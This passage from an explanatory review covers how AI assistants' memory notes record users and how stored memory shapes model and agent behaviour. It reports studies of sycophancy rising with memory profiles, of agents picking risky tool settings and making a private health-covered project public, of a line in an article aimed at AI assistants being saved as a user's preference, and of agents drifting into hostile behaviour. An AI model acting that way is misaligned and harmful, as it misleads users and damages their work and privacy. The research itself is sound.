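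The new profile is harder to study than a list. The summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on, so a researcher who reads it sees only part of the memory. The software also updates the profile over time. In OpenAI's example, a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past trip after the date passes. If the user seems more anxious in one reading of the profile than in another, the cause could be a change in the person, in what they asked about, or in how the software rewrote the text.

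OpenAI's memory tests don't measure personality. The Decoder reports success rates of 82.8 percent for recalling facts, 71.3 percent for following preferences and 75.1 percent for keeping information up to date. A memory system could score well on all three and still give a wrong impression of someone's character.

### What donated notes contain

Researchers can study real notes because users can download their ChatGPT data and donate it. The studies below analyse saved memories from the older system, so their results may not apply to the prose profiles.

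For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe. They found 2,050 memory notes from 65 of them. They searched the message before each note for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget" to see whether the user had asked for it. Only 84 notes (4 percent) followed such a request, and ChatGPT wrote the rest without being asked.

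A word search can miss some requests, such as "from now on, call me Sam". But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, allowed for misspellings and for phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and still classed over 95 percent of notes as unrequested. These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that saved memories "relied on strong cues". OpenAI's example of such a cue is an explicit instruction to remember something.

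Unrequested notes have an advantage over questionnaires in personality research, because users can't shape a note to make themselves look good if they don't know ChatGPT is taking it. But they don't check it either. A saved note falls somewhere between a self-report and an observer's rating, since the user supplies the material and the model interprets it.

Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the notes for seven kinds of mental content, and it labelled 52 percent of them with at least one kind. Of the notes with at least one, 73 percent contained a desire, 16 percent an intention, 14 percent an emotion and 11 percent a belief (a note could contain several). Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels matched GPT-4o's about 93 percent of the time.

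These categories are much broader than personality. A "desire" can be any preference or goal. Two people may both want to change careers, one out of curiosity and the other because they dread their current job. Dash and colleagues describe a continuum with momentary states at one end, stable traits at the other, and goals and similar adaptations in between. They find that ChatGPT mostly stores goals and similar adaptations.

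Notes about emotions are closer to a Big Five trait, but the percentages imply only about 150 of them in the whole dataset, or a little over two for each participant with any notes. One example describes a user who sometimes feels lonely despite having friends and family, which is some evidence about neuroticism. But two such notes can't show whether the person is lonelier or more anxious than most people.

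Many users in a larger dataset also had few or no saved notes. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* uses 12,112 notes from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. He started with over 1,200 donated exports, but more than a third of the donors had no saved notes. Users with notes had about 16 on average, but only 577 had three or more, and the remaining quarter had one or two.

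Garimella had GPT-5 label the notes. About 65 percent contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works, such as a wish for short answers in bullet points. It is hard to infer a trait from such a note, because someone might want short answers out of impatience or because they read on a phone. He found that users had explicitly requested only 0.6 percent of the notes, an even smaller share than in the other studies. He describes the analysis as a first pass whose results may need manual checking. It probably draws on the same pool of donations as Zaman and Hoque's study, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

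### Why a faithful note can mislead

According to the abstract of *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 84 percent of the notes are "directly grounded in user context". It would be easy to take this to mean that 84 percent of the notes are accurate, but the figure measures shared words. For each note, Dash and colleagues calculated

overlap = words in the note that also occur in the comparison text / all words in the note,

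and then averaged over the notes. They repeated this with longer and longer comparison texts. GPT-4o also judged whether each note followed from the text, on a scale from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated).

| Comparison text | Average word overlap | Average rating by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Message that triggered the note | 47% | 3.4 |
| Plus earlier messages in the conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
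| Plus earlier notes from the conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| Plus notes from all past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

Word overlap is a weak test of meaning. If a user writes "my sister hates conflict, but I don't mind it" and the note is "User hates conflict", two of the note's three words match even though the note is wrong. Overlap also can't fall as the comparison text gets longer, so some of the rise from 47 to 84 percent would occur even if the extra text were unrelated to the note. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier notes influence later ones. If they are right, five notes about anxiety might all come from one remark, and counting them as five observations would overstate the evidence.

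GPT-4o's ratings are more informative. With the longest comparison text, it rated 77 percent of the notes as things users had said outright or in other words. It rated another 14 percent as following logically from what users had said, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Two of the researchers rated 50 examples and agreed with GPT-4o about 94 percent of the time. Some notes with low ratings may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o wasn't given. Others went beyond what the user had said. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but it could be wrong if the user was choosing music for a friend.

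By this measure most notes are faithful to the conversation, but they can still be wrong about the person. Garimella found a note recording a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. The note may reflect exactly what the user wrote, but it is not evidence that a clinician would agree.

Notes also lack the common set of questions that makes questionnaire scores comparable. Everyone who takes the BFI-44 rates the same 44 phrases, so a low neuroticism score means the person disagreed with statements about worrying. If someone's notes don't mention worry, that person might only use ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets. If a researcher scored the missing evidence as low neuroticism, people who discuss their private lives with the assistant would look more neurotic than people who don't, even if they worry equally often.

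Some notes are about people other than the user. In Garimella's data, 5.8 percent contained identifying information about such people, such as the behaviour of an ex-partner. He also mentions notes of what coworkers think of the user. The user has chosen which of these opinions to pass on, so they don't provide the outside view that psychologists look for in ratings by acquaintances.

### How one remark becomes a trait

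Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT tends to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. Their evidence comes from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Donated logs show which stored note followed which message, but not what the model would have written if the user had left out a particular remark.

Cahyono made that comparison in an experiment with five models, published as *Remembered as Brief* (2026). A simulated user asked for help with something unrelated to their character, such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu. The user also mentioned that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The model then wrote notes about the user from the chat. In a control version, the user made the same request without the remark.

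After the remark, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash recorded it in 100 percent of episodes, GPT-6 Luna in 99 percent and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 78 percent. Without the remark, the models wrote something similar in 0 to 5 percent of episodes. GPT-6 Luna's note began, "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult". The same note also contained an instruction for the assistant to use gentle, reassuring language.

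The low rate in the control version shows that the models rarely invented this trait for a user who hadn't mentioned it. However, the high rates overstate how often a deployed assistant would save such a remark, because Cahyono had the models write notes after every session. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, fewer than one in ten messages led to a note.

The remark was also fairly general. "I get anxious" already describes a tendency, so "gets anxious easily" in the note adds only a little. A harder test would check whether the note keeps "today" and "this form" when the user says "This form is making me nervous today."

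Another part of the experiment comes closer to this test. The user asked for a two-line summary of one news article, and in 45 percent of episodes GLM-5.3 Flash recorded a general preference for brevity. Someone reading the notes later could not tell that the preference rested on one request.

Notes can even describe a preference the user never expressed. When the article contained a line addressed to AI assistants, Gemini and DeepSeek saved it as the user's preference in every episode. According to one note, the user prefers very short answers and doesn't want warnings. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the line, so the error is avoidable. Cahyono recommends that memory systems store the source of each belief about a user. This would also help researchers distinguish between traits the user described, traits the model inferred and sentences from a web page.

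### Comparing chats with questionnaires

A researcher could test whether notes measure personality by scoring each user's notes for the Big Five and correlating those scores with the same user's questionnaire results. None of the studies above did this, and possibly no published study has. The closest evidence comes from comparisons between questionnaires and the conversations themselves.

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) used conversations designed to assess personality. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 33 people 20 open questions, four for each trait, and followed up on the answers. One question about conscientiousness, for example, concerned something important the person had to get done that week. Another model read all 20 transcripts and estimated the five traits. The participants then completed the 50-item IPIP questionnaire.

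The two sets of scores correlated .58 for extraversion, .46 for openness, .44 for neuroticism, .42 for conscientiousness and .38 for agreeableness. These correlations are about as high as those between people's self-ratings and ratings by people who know them (.32 to .47 in the European samples described earlier). Extraversion had the highest correlation, as it often does when people rate each other, but with 33 participants, the differences between traits could be due to chance. The 95 percent interval around .38, for example, runs from about .04 to .64.

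Matšenas and colleagues also call the conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism scores "statistically equivalent" between methods, but their evidence is only that the averages didn't differ significantly. A real difference can fail to reach significance in a small sample, and the p-value for conscientiousness was .084. Two methods can also produce the same average while ranking people differently. When the researchers grouped the ten scores by similarity, conscientiousness from the chats was closer to extraversion than to conscientiousness from the questionnaire, which is a sign of poor discriminant validity.

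The design also made agreement more likely. One question was whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, which is close to a questionnaire item on extraversion. Everyone had the conversations before rating themselves, so their answers may have influenced their ratings. Most importantly, each person answered questions about all five traits, whereas ChatGPT users talk about whatever they need help with.

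Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had a much larger sample and less encouraging results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* used 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences, along with their answers to a ten-item version of the BFI. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and DeepSeek, and concluded that current models have a limited ability to infer Big Five traits from natural speech. These interviews probably revealed more about personality than a typical request to a chatbot would.

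In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), ETH Zurich researchers Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 ordinary ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained classifiers to predict their personality traits. The classifiers used RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than those behind current assistants. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports an accuracy of up to 60 percent for traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability.

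How good a result 60 percent is depends on how many groups the classifier chooses from. With two equal groups, high and low, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and 60 percent corresponds to a correlation of about .20 under the conversion in the first section. With three equal groups, guessing would be right a third of the time, so 60 percent would be a much better result. "Up to" also means 60 percent is the best figure, not the average over traits.

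Even at the lower value, ordinary chats would contain some information about personality. That could be useful to a company targeting advertising at millions of people, because a small advantage adds up, but it would be a poor basis for describing one person. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), which infers personality profiles from public chat logs, warns against treating those profiles as reliable assessments of individual users.

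Models may also fall back on a default when they know little about a user. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this by comparing a model's guesses about users' age, gender and nationality with what the users had reported. With identifying details removed from the chats, the model guessed that half the women were men and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. It also got the nationality of about half the Pakistani users wrong, often guessing American or British. If models guess at personality in the same way, users whose chats reveal little would all get similar profiles, which could look plausible individually but would be useless for telling people apart.

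Some of the data needed to test stored notes may already exist. Dash and colleagues found the notes in the chat histories that users download from ChatGPT. If the histories donated to the ETH Zurich study include them too, the researchers could score the notes and the full chats against the same trait measures to see how much information about personality the notes retain.

### Trait notes and concrete notes

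An assistant that can keep only a short note about a person has to choose between describing their character and recording specific facts about them. In *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of note better predicts what someone will say next, using interviews that an AI had conducted with 188 people for user research.

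For each interview, a model read what the person had said in the earlier part and wrote two notes of about 100 words each. The concrete note kept facts and experiences, while the trait note left out all objects, places, events and numbers. If someone described a disappointing online purchase, the concrete note might mention the shop and the faulty product, and the trait note might call them a careful buyer who is slow to trust. Another model then used one of the notes and the person's answers to screening questions to predict their replies later in the interview.

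A judge model graded each prediction from 0, for a contradiction or an off-topic answer, to 3, for the same content at a similar level of detail. Qin and colleagues divided the grades by 3 to get scores from 0 to 1. Over 1,768 questions, concrete notes averaged .2636 and trait notes .2477. The difference of .0158, calculated from unrounded scores, has a 95 percent interval from .0044 to .0271.

The concrete notes' advantage of .0158 is small, equivalent to raising about one prediction in 21 by one grade, which is worth a third of a point. Both scores are also low, since an average of .26 is below grade 1, which the judge gave to predictions that had the right general direction but missed or changed the main content. The concrete notes were about 17 words longer on average, which may explain part of their lead. The score difference was similar when Qin and colleagues compared only pairs whose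 lengths differed by at most 15 words, but unclear when they lowered the limit to 10.

Both kinds of note did worse than the full record of what the person had said earlier in the interview. In a second experiment with newly generated answers, the concrete notes scored .0140 higher than the trait notes, and the full record scored .0253 higher than the concrete notes. The trait notes were therefore about .039 below the full record, equivalent to one grade in every eight or nine predictions. Having the model write three answers and combine them did not make up for what the notes had left out, and with concrete notes it lowered the score by .0123.

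The full record was about three times as long as a note, so its advantage could have come from length alone. Qin and colleagues therefore selected sentences from the record that shared distinctive words with the question, until they reached the length of the concrete note. In a test with 500 new people, these sentences beat the note by .0127, although an earlier test had been inconclusive. Simply keeping the most recent sentences also beat the note. A model's rewriting can therefore lose useful information even when the note is no shorter than the alternative. It is unclear whether the loss comes from the wording or the choice of what to keep.

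The experiment doesn't show that personality traits are useless for prediction. The trait notes were free descriptions, not Big Five scores, and nobody compared them with a questionnaire. The predicted answers came from the same interview as the notes, so an account of a faulty product is likely to help with the next question about online shopping. A description of someone as careful and slow to trust might do relatively better on questions about choosing a doctor or lending money to a friend.

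## How stored memory changes the way an assistant or agent behaves

A note about a user can also change the assistant's behaviour, as in the first section's example of Anna. Memory can have a similar effect on an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, sometimes over many sessions. Some agents keep a record of their own past, which can shape their character as well as inform them about a user.

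### How a user's habits get into an agent's work

When an agent uses a tool, it chooses the tool's settings, such as how thoroughly to check a file. Users often don't see these choices. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether notes about a user's private life lead agents to choose worse settings for professional tools, an effect they call tool drift.

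In one scenario, Marcus manages the product catalogue of an online home-goods shop. A few days before a sale, he asks the agent to merge a large batch of supplier data into the live catalogue. Three of the tool's settings matter: how thoroughly it validates the data ("quick", "standard" or "comprehensive"), how hard it looks for duplicates ("basic", "fuzzy" or "deep"), and whether it first saves a copy of the catalogue so that someone can undo the merge. With a sale coming up, the sensible choices are "comprehensive" validation, a "deep" search for duplicates and a saved copy.

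According to the agent's notes, Marcus takes three-minute showers, skims novels, gives new gadgets a basic check instead of reading the manual, and never backs up his phone. None of these habits concern his work, but the researchers expected them to shift the settings to "quick", "basic" and no copy.

The drift score is the share of critical settings that got worse compared with a run without notes. If two of Marcus's three settings got worse, the score would be .67. A comparison run of each scenario used neutral notes, for example that Marcus plays the guitar and walks a neighbour's dog.

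The 105 scenarios covered five traits (impatience, frugality, minimalism, tolerance of risk and self-reliance) in seven fields of work, from healthcare to marketing, with three scenarios for each combination. Across the eight models tested, notes about these traits worsened an average of 38% to 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. Extra text alone therefore can't explain the effect.

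These rates come from a deliberate worst case. Claude Opus 4.6 revised each scenario over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift more, and the researchers kept the most effective version. On a judge's scale from 1 to 5, drift averaged 1.86 in the original scenarios and 3.37 after one revision. Ordinary notes would probably have a much smaller effect. Dabas and colleagues say their benchmark measures how susceptible models are, and that nobody has yet measured how often tool drift happens in ordinary use.

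Some of the drift also came from words that the notes shared with the request or the settings. Marcus gives his novels a "quick scan", for example, and "quick" is one of the settings. When the researchers replaced the notes with ones about the same trait that shared no such words, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85 percent of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41 percent. Both still drifted more than they did with neutral notes, so the meaning of the notes mattered too.

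The researchers calculated steering directions for Llama 3.3 70B by comparing its activations when it was instructed to show a trait in its tool use with its activations when it was instructed to show the opposite. Notes about a user with the trait shifted the activations in the same direction as instructions to show it. Steering the other way restored the correct value in 49 of 66 cases where a setting had drifted.

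A description of an impatient user therefore affects the model somewhat like an instruction to act impatiently. The agent may have been careless, or it may have been choosing what it thought Marcus would want. Both would produce the same settings, so the merge alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The steering result doesn't settle this either, because an instruction to hurry could work in either way.

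The drift persisted when memory software stored and retrieved the notes. The software often dropped personal circumstances and kept a general preference, much as Cahyono's models turned one request for a short summary into a lasting wish for brevity. "Prefers quick checks" is harder to recognise as irrelevant to a catalogue than "skims novels". Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes reduced its rate of worsened settings from .50 to .33, still far above the .07 with neutral notes.

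Dabas and colleagues also had a model scan the descriptions of 6,062 real tools, and it flagged 10 percent as vulnerable. They ran their stress test on 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and produced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. Applied to the whole collection, these rates suggest that about 14 percent of the tools are vulnerable (.10 × .84 + .90 × .06). In one test, which used a copy of a tool's description, the agent made a private code project public even though US health-privacy law covered the project.

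### Agreement with the user

Researchers have used sycophancy, among other behaviours, to check self-rated agreeableness. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophancy changes when a model has real information about a user. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each.

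The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if an LLM judge found no suggestion in it that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered without any context, with a student's conversations in the context window, or with a memory profile built from those conversations. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

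| Model | Sycophantic without context (%) | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |

Memory changed the models' ranking on sycophancy as well as their rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic model without context, but with a memory profile its rate would be about 75 percent, far above that of GPT 5.1. A developer who wanted the less sycophantic of the two for an assistant with memory would therefore pick the wrong one if they tested them without it.

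Jain and colleagues suggest that the increase may come more from the instruction to personalise the answer, which the models received with each profile, than from the information about the user. Testing the instruction with an empty profile or another student's profile would have separated the two effects, but they didn't do this.

Two other results suggest that the students' personalities mattered little. In the two models where the researchers checked, sycophancy was not significantly related to how accurately the model could guess a student's personality. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The figures for Llama are less certain because the researchers excluded many conversations that made it produce nonsense.

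The more accurately a model could guess a student's political views, the closer the student found its explanations of political topics to those views. So memory can make an assistant more agreeable in general, or fit its answers to a particular user, and a single sycophancy score would not distinguish the two.

### Different reasons for similar advice

Personal information can change a model's reasoning even when its advice still sounds sensible. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 422 questions that have no single right answer. Three annotators judged that the questions don't depend on who is asking. The researchers then added a user attribute such as age, occupation or disability, so the experiment concerns facts about users, not their personality traits.

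A language model labelled each step of the written reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value, such as preventing harm or expressing feelings. The researchers measured how much the sequence of labels changed. Suppose a model's three steps are "protective, protective, practical" without the attribute and "protective, personal, practical" with it. The best alignment of the two sequences leaves one mismatch, so the score is 1/3, or .33.

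Reasoning varies from run to run, so Fang and colleagues compared each change with that normal variation. On one of their two measures, attributes changed the reasoning by .75 to .98 standard deviations in Qwen3-4B and .77 to .90 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only .35 to .49 in GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. Filler words and extra spaces had no significant effect in the two models they used to validate the method.

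The experiment may overstate the effect of stored notes because the researchers put the attribute directly before the question. If someone mentions a disability and then asks about a dispute at work, most listeners would assume that the disability is relevant. When software inserts a note from an earlier session, the user has not implied that it is relevant. The steps the model writes out also may not show how it reached its answer.

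### Remembering something without acting on it

Assistants also fail to use notes that matter. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026), a user asks for help with an email that mentions a peanut allergy. The assistant stores the allergy but recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts in a later session.

Feng and colleagues tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and personal facts of 50 synthetic users. For each one, they asked a direct question in one session, such as whether the user has any allergies. In another, they made a request where the information should matter but didn't mention it. A judge compared the answer with one from the same model without memory, and the system passed if its memory had made the answer more suitable. The main measure is

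utilisation rate = items recalled and acted on / items recalled.

An assistant can recall a user's preference without acting on it. With the whole conversation history in its context window, GPT-4o-mini acted on only 16.3 percent of the preferences it recalled. With Mem0, software that extracts short facts from conversations, the rate rose to 54.6 percent. Even the best system, based on Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds. Rates were lowest for health and emotional needs, where a mistake could do the most harm.

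A system can recall a fact in one session but not in the next. For example, a question about allergies leads the software to a note about peanuts, but a request for a Thai dish may not. A system can also recall a fact without acting on it. Researchers examined 722 such cases in Mem0. Supplying the original conversation fixed 31 percent of them. In another 53 percent, the model acted on the information only when the researchers stated it outright. In the remaining 16 percent, it failed to act even then.

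Asking an assistant what it remembers about a user is a poor way to predict how it will treat them. A few irrelevant notes had a large effect in the tool drift experiments, but those experiments placed the notes directly in the system prompt and chose them to match the tool's settings. Feng and colleagues instead scattered each user's 20 target items among 50 to 70 others. How much a note influences behaviour depends on whether the software retrieves it and how obviously it suggests a particular action.

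### Inferring a character from its memories

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can infer what kind of character it should be from the character's own memories alone. It uses 11 fictional characters. Each of the Big Five traits has one character who is high on it and one who is low, and the remaining character is average on all five. A language model wrote 1,000 memories for each character, covering ages 6 to 50.

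The test has 673 multiple-choice questions about what a character would do in a situation. The wrong options are what other characters would do, so they are all plausible. In one question, the character files the same complaint about a local injustice in all four options. The character is very introverted and fairly conscientious, so the right answer is to prepare alone and write a short complaint. The other options involve recruiting allies, moralising or assigning blame.

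The 16 models received each character's occupation but not its traits. Without memories, they scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. With 30 memories retrieved for each question, their accuracy ranged from 33.0 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini to 64.9 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Memories can therefore convey a character's traits without naming them, but models miss much of what the memories contain. On a subset of 150 questions, four psychology students given the same information averaged 80.8 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

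Peng and colleagues varied the memories on 176 of the questions to test whether it mattered whose memories they were. This affected accuracy more than whether the memories were relevant. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 42.6 percent with the character's own memories of relevant events, 36.7 percent with a random selection of the character's own memories, and 23.5 percent with another character's memories that were relevant to the situation.

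Models that followed the borrowed memories would be expected to score slightly below chance. Each question includes the answers of three of the ten other characters, so the donor's answer is among the options about 30 percent of the time. If a model picks that answer 42.6 percent of the time, as it does with the right memories, and otherwise guesses among the other three options, it would choose the target's answer on 19 percent of those questions. With 25 percent on the remaining questions, its overall score would be about 23 percent. This estimate is close to the observed result, but the match is only suggestive because the calculation assumes that the donors and wrong options were chosen at random.

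The models' default character may also have affected the results. Accuracy with memories averaged 57.9 percent for the highly conscientious character, but 28.1 percent for the very unconscientious one and 28.3 percent for the one low in openness. Default assistants usually describe themselves as conscientious and open, so characters low in those traits may be harder for them to portray.

These memories are more revealing than a real agent's record would be, because a language model wrote them to fit the trait profile and experts judged the answers against the same profile. That shared profile also helps explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with the profile alone (73.0 percent) than with memories alone, and best with both (77.7 percent). Choosing what a character would do is also easier than behaving like that character over a long conversation.

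### Exchanging memories between agents

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, studied fifty agents that chose what to write in their own memories. The agents all ran on the same Qwen model but had different persona prompts and no assigned goals. They could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. The researchers ran this society ten times from the same starting point, for a total of 700 hours.

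At fixed times, the researchers copied the agents and gave the copies tests that included personality measures. The original agents never saw the tests, so the questions couldn't influence their later behaviour the way questionnaires did in earlier experiments. They also used the agents' activations to estimate which traits and emotions the agents expressed while communicating.

The agents' personality scores were related to the average expression of 199 of 241 traits but only 2 of 11 emotions. The scores did not predict which agents would become regular contacts. What the agents expressed in their first two hours together predicted this better, and pairs whose expressed traits were both similar and unusually strong became regular contacts at 1.3 times the normal rate. The scores partly reflected the agents' typical manner, but not the passing states that seem to have helped form relationships.

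In 20 pairs of agents, the researchers then gave one agent (the recipient) either the persona prompt or the memory of the other (the donor). Each transfer moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60 percent of the way towards the donor's, with memory having a slightly larger effect.

The experiment changed only the memory, not the model or the persona prompt, so it is good evidence that memory affects an agent's behaviour. It doesn't show that experience had given the agents new personalities, because each agent wrote its memory while following its persona prompt. A sociable agent probably recorded more about its friends, and in a friendlier tone, so an agent given that memory also gets some of the sociable persona.

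The effect sizes also suggest that the persona and the memory contain some of the same information about the character. Exchanging both should turn one agent into the other, a move of 100 percent. If the two made separate contributions, their shares would add up to 100 percent, but they add up to about 120.

Comparing copies of one agent from different runs would be cleaner, since the copies share a persona but have had different conversations with different people. If swapping their memories also swapped their measured traits, the difference in traits would have to come from what had happened to them or what they had chosen to record.

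Alisch and colleagues also restarted an agent in the running society with another agent's accumulated state, and from its next turn it behaved like the other agent. The effect therefore isn't limited to test answers. But an agent that inherits another's contacts and unfinished plans has reason to continue them, whatever its own traits are.

### Changing only the character file

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, changed the persona instead. They used OpenClaw, agent software that stores each agent's character, working rules and memory in separate text files. In one experiment, four agents differed from a standard agent only in the character file, SOUL.md. All five ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and spent a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with about 400 sessions each.

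The Oracle, told to speak rarely but with certainty, averaged 9 words per post or comment, compared with 92 for the standard agent and 261 for the helpful Explainer. The argumentative Contrarian used 33 phrases of disagreement, such as "however" or "I disagree", per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the standard agent.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the character file is the strongest influence on behaviour, ahead of the choice of model. Their evidence is clearest for the Oracle and the Explainer. The other two characters and the standard agent averaged 84 to 122 words, a narrower range than the 92 to 216 words across five models with the standard character file. The researchers designed the characters to differ in how much they share, so differences in length mostly show that the agents followed their instructions. Each character had only one agent, so chance events on the network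 could explain some of the smaller differences.

The experiment also can't show whether character matters more than memory, because nobody swapped memories between these agents. It does show that an assigned character can remain recognisable over a week of use. The researchers prevented the agents from editing their own character files. When agents can edit the file, it becomes part of their stored memory, and Wilson and colleagues cite cases in which such agents drifted into hostile behaviour.

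### Testing an assistant that keeps notes

Most of the questionnaire studies described earlier tested models without stored memory, so their scores may not describe the same models once they have notes about a user. None of the experiments on user notes gave a default assistant a personality questionnaire both with and without the notes. It is therefore unclear how much the notes would change its self-ratings. The sycophancy results show that notes can change behaviour a great deal, and that the size of the change varies between models.

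A developer could run the same questionnaire and tasks with no stored notes, with neutral notes, and with notes about several realistic users. If the scores vary more between users than between models, an individual user would learn very little from a ranking of models by agreeableness.

Memory also makes separate sessions less effective at preventing one test from priming another. An assistant that rates itself as independent in one session could save a note about that rating, and the software could load the note into the context window before the sycophancy test. Running each test on a fresh copy that starts with the same stored notes would prevent this.

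## Combining questionnaire, conversation and memory in one study

When two methods give similar scores for a trait, studying that trait alone can't show whether the agreement comes from the trait or from the way it was measured. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, which they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

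Campbell and Fiske reasoned that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. When classmates rate a pupil's honesty, their ratings depend on the pupil's honesty and on how they rate people they like. Liking would also raise the pupil's scores for courtesy and poise, so a researcher can detect its effect in the correlations between different traits.

### Four criteria for a valid measure

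Campbell and Fiske set out what the table should look like if the measures are valid:

- Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
- These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
- They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern throughout the table. If courtesy goes with honesty more than with poise in one part, it should do so in the others.

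The first criterion is about convergent validity, and the rest are about discriminant validity.

One of their examples shows why a same-trait correlation means little by itself. Peers rated the intelligence and effort of 166 people, who also had objective scores for both. The ratings correlated with the matching objective scores at .46 for intelligence and .40 for effort. But objective effort correlated more strongly with peer-rated intelligence, at .46, than with peer-rated effort. The two peer ratings also correlated at .66 with each other, compared with .10 for the two objective scores. The peers had apparently formed one overall impression of each person, which psychologists call a halo effect.

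Few measures meet all the criteria. In most of the data sets that Campbell and Fiske found, the method influenced scores more than the trait did. Some of their best results came from 124 clinical psychology students who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings of assertiveness correlated at .46. There were also 42 correlations between assertiveness as rated by one source, self or teammates, and a different trait as rated by the other. Only one of these was higher than .46, the .48 between self-rated assertiveness and talkativeness as rated by teammates.

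The methods also need to be independent. A bias shared by two methods raises all the correlations between them, including those for the same trait. A researcher then has to check how much higher the same-trait correlations are than the others.

### An invented example with three views

Suppose a developer has 150 agents, each with its own persona prompt and a file of notes about its past. The developer measures each agent's assertiveness and respectfulness from a questionnaire, from the notes and from conversations. The correlations in this table are invented.

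| | Questionnaire: assertive | Questionnaire: respectful | Memory: assertive | Memory: respectful | Conversation: assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: respectful | .55 | | | | |
| Memory: assertive | .45 | .35 | | | |
| Memory: respectful | .35 | .40 | .50 | | |
| Conversation: assertive | .20 | .10 | .25 | .15 | |
| Conversation: respectful | .10 | .20 | .10 | .20 | .05 |

A developer who looked only at the same-trait correlations of .45 and .40 would conclude that the questionnaire and the notes agree about each agent's personality. These correlations are about as high as those between people's self-ratings and ratings by others who know them.

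However, the questionnaire and the notes also correlate .35 when they measure different traits. Knowing how respectful an agent's notes make it look is almost as useful for predicting its self-rated assertiveness as knowing how assertive they make it look. If the influences on the scores simply add up, subtraction gives a rough idea of their sizes:

- common to both traits and both views: .35
- specific to the trait: .45 − .35 = .10 for assertiveness, and .40 − .35 = .05 for respectfulness
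- specific to the questionnaire: .55 − .35 = .20
- specific to the notes: .50 − .35 = .15

Most of the agreement between the questionnaire and the notes therefore doesn't depend on which trait the developer measured. The same-trait correlations are higher than .35, as the second criterion requires, but with 150 agents neither difference would be statistically significant. Both are lower than the correlations of .55 and .50 within each view, so they fail the third criterion. The fourth can't be tested because two traits have only one relationship between them, which leaves no pattern to compare.

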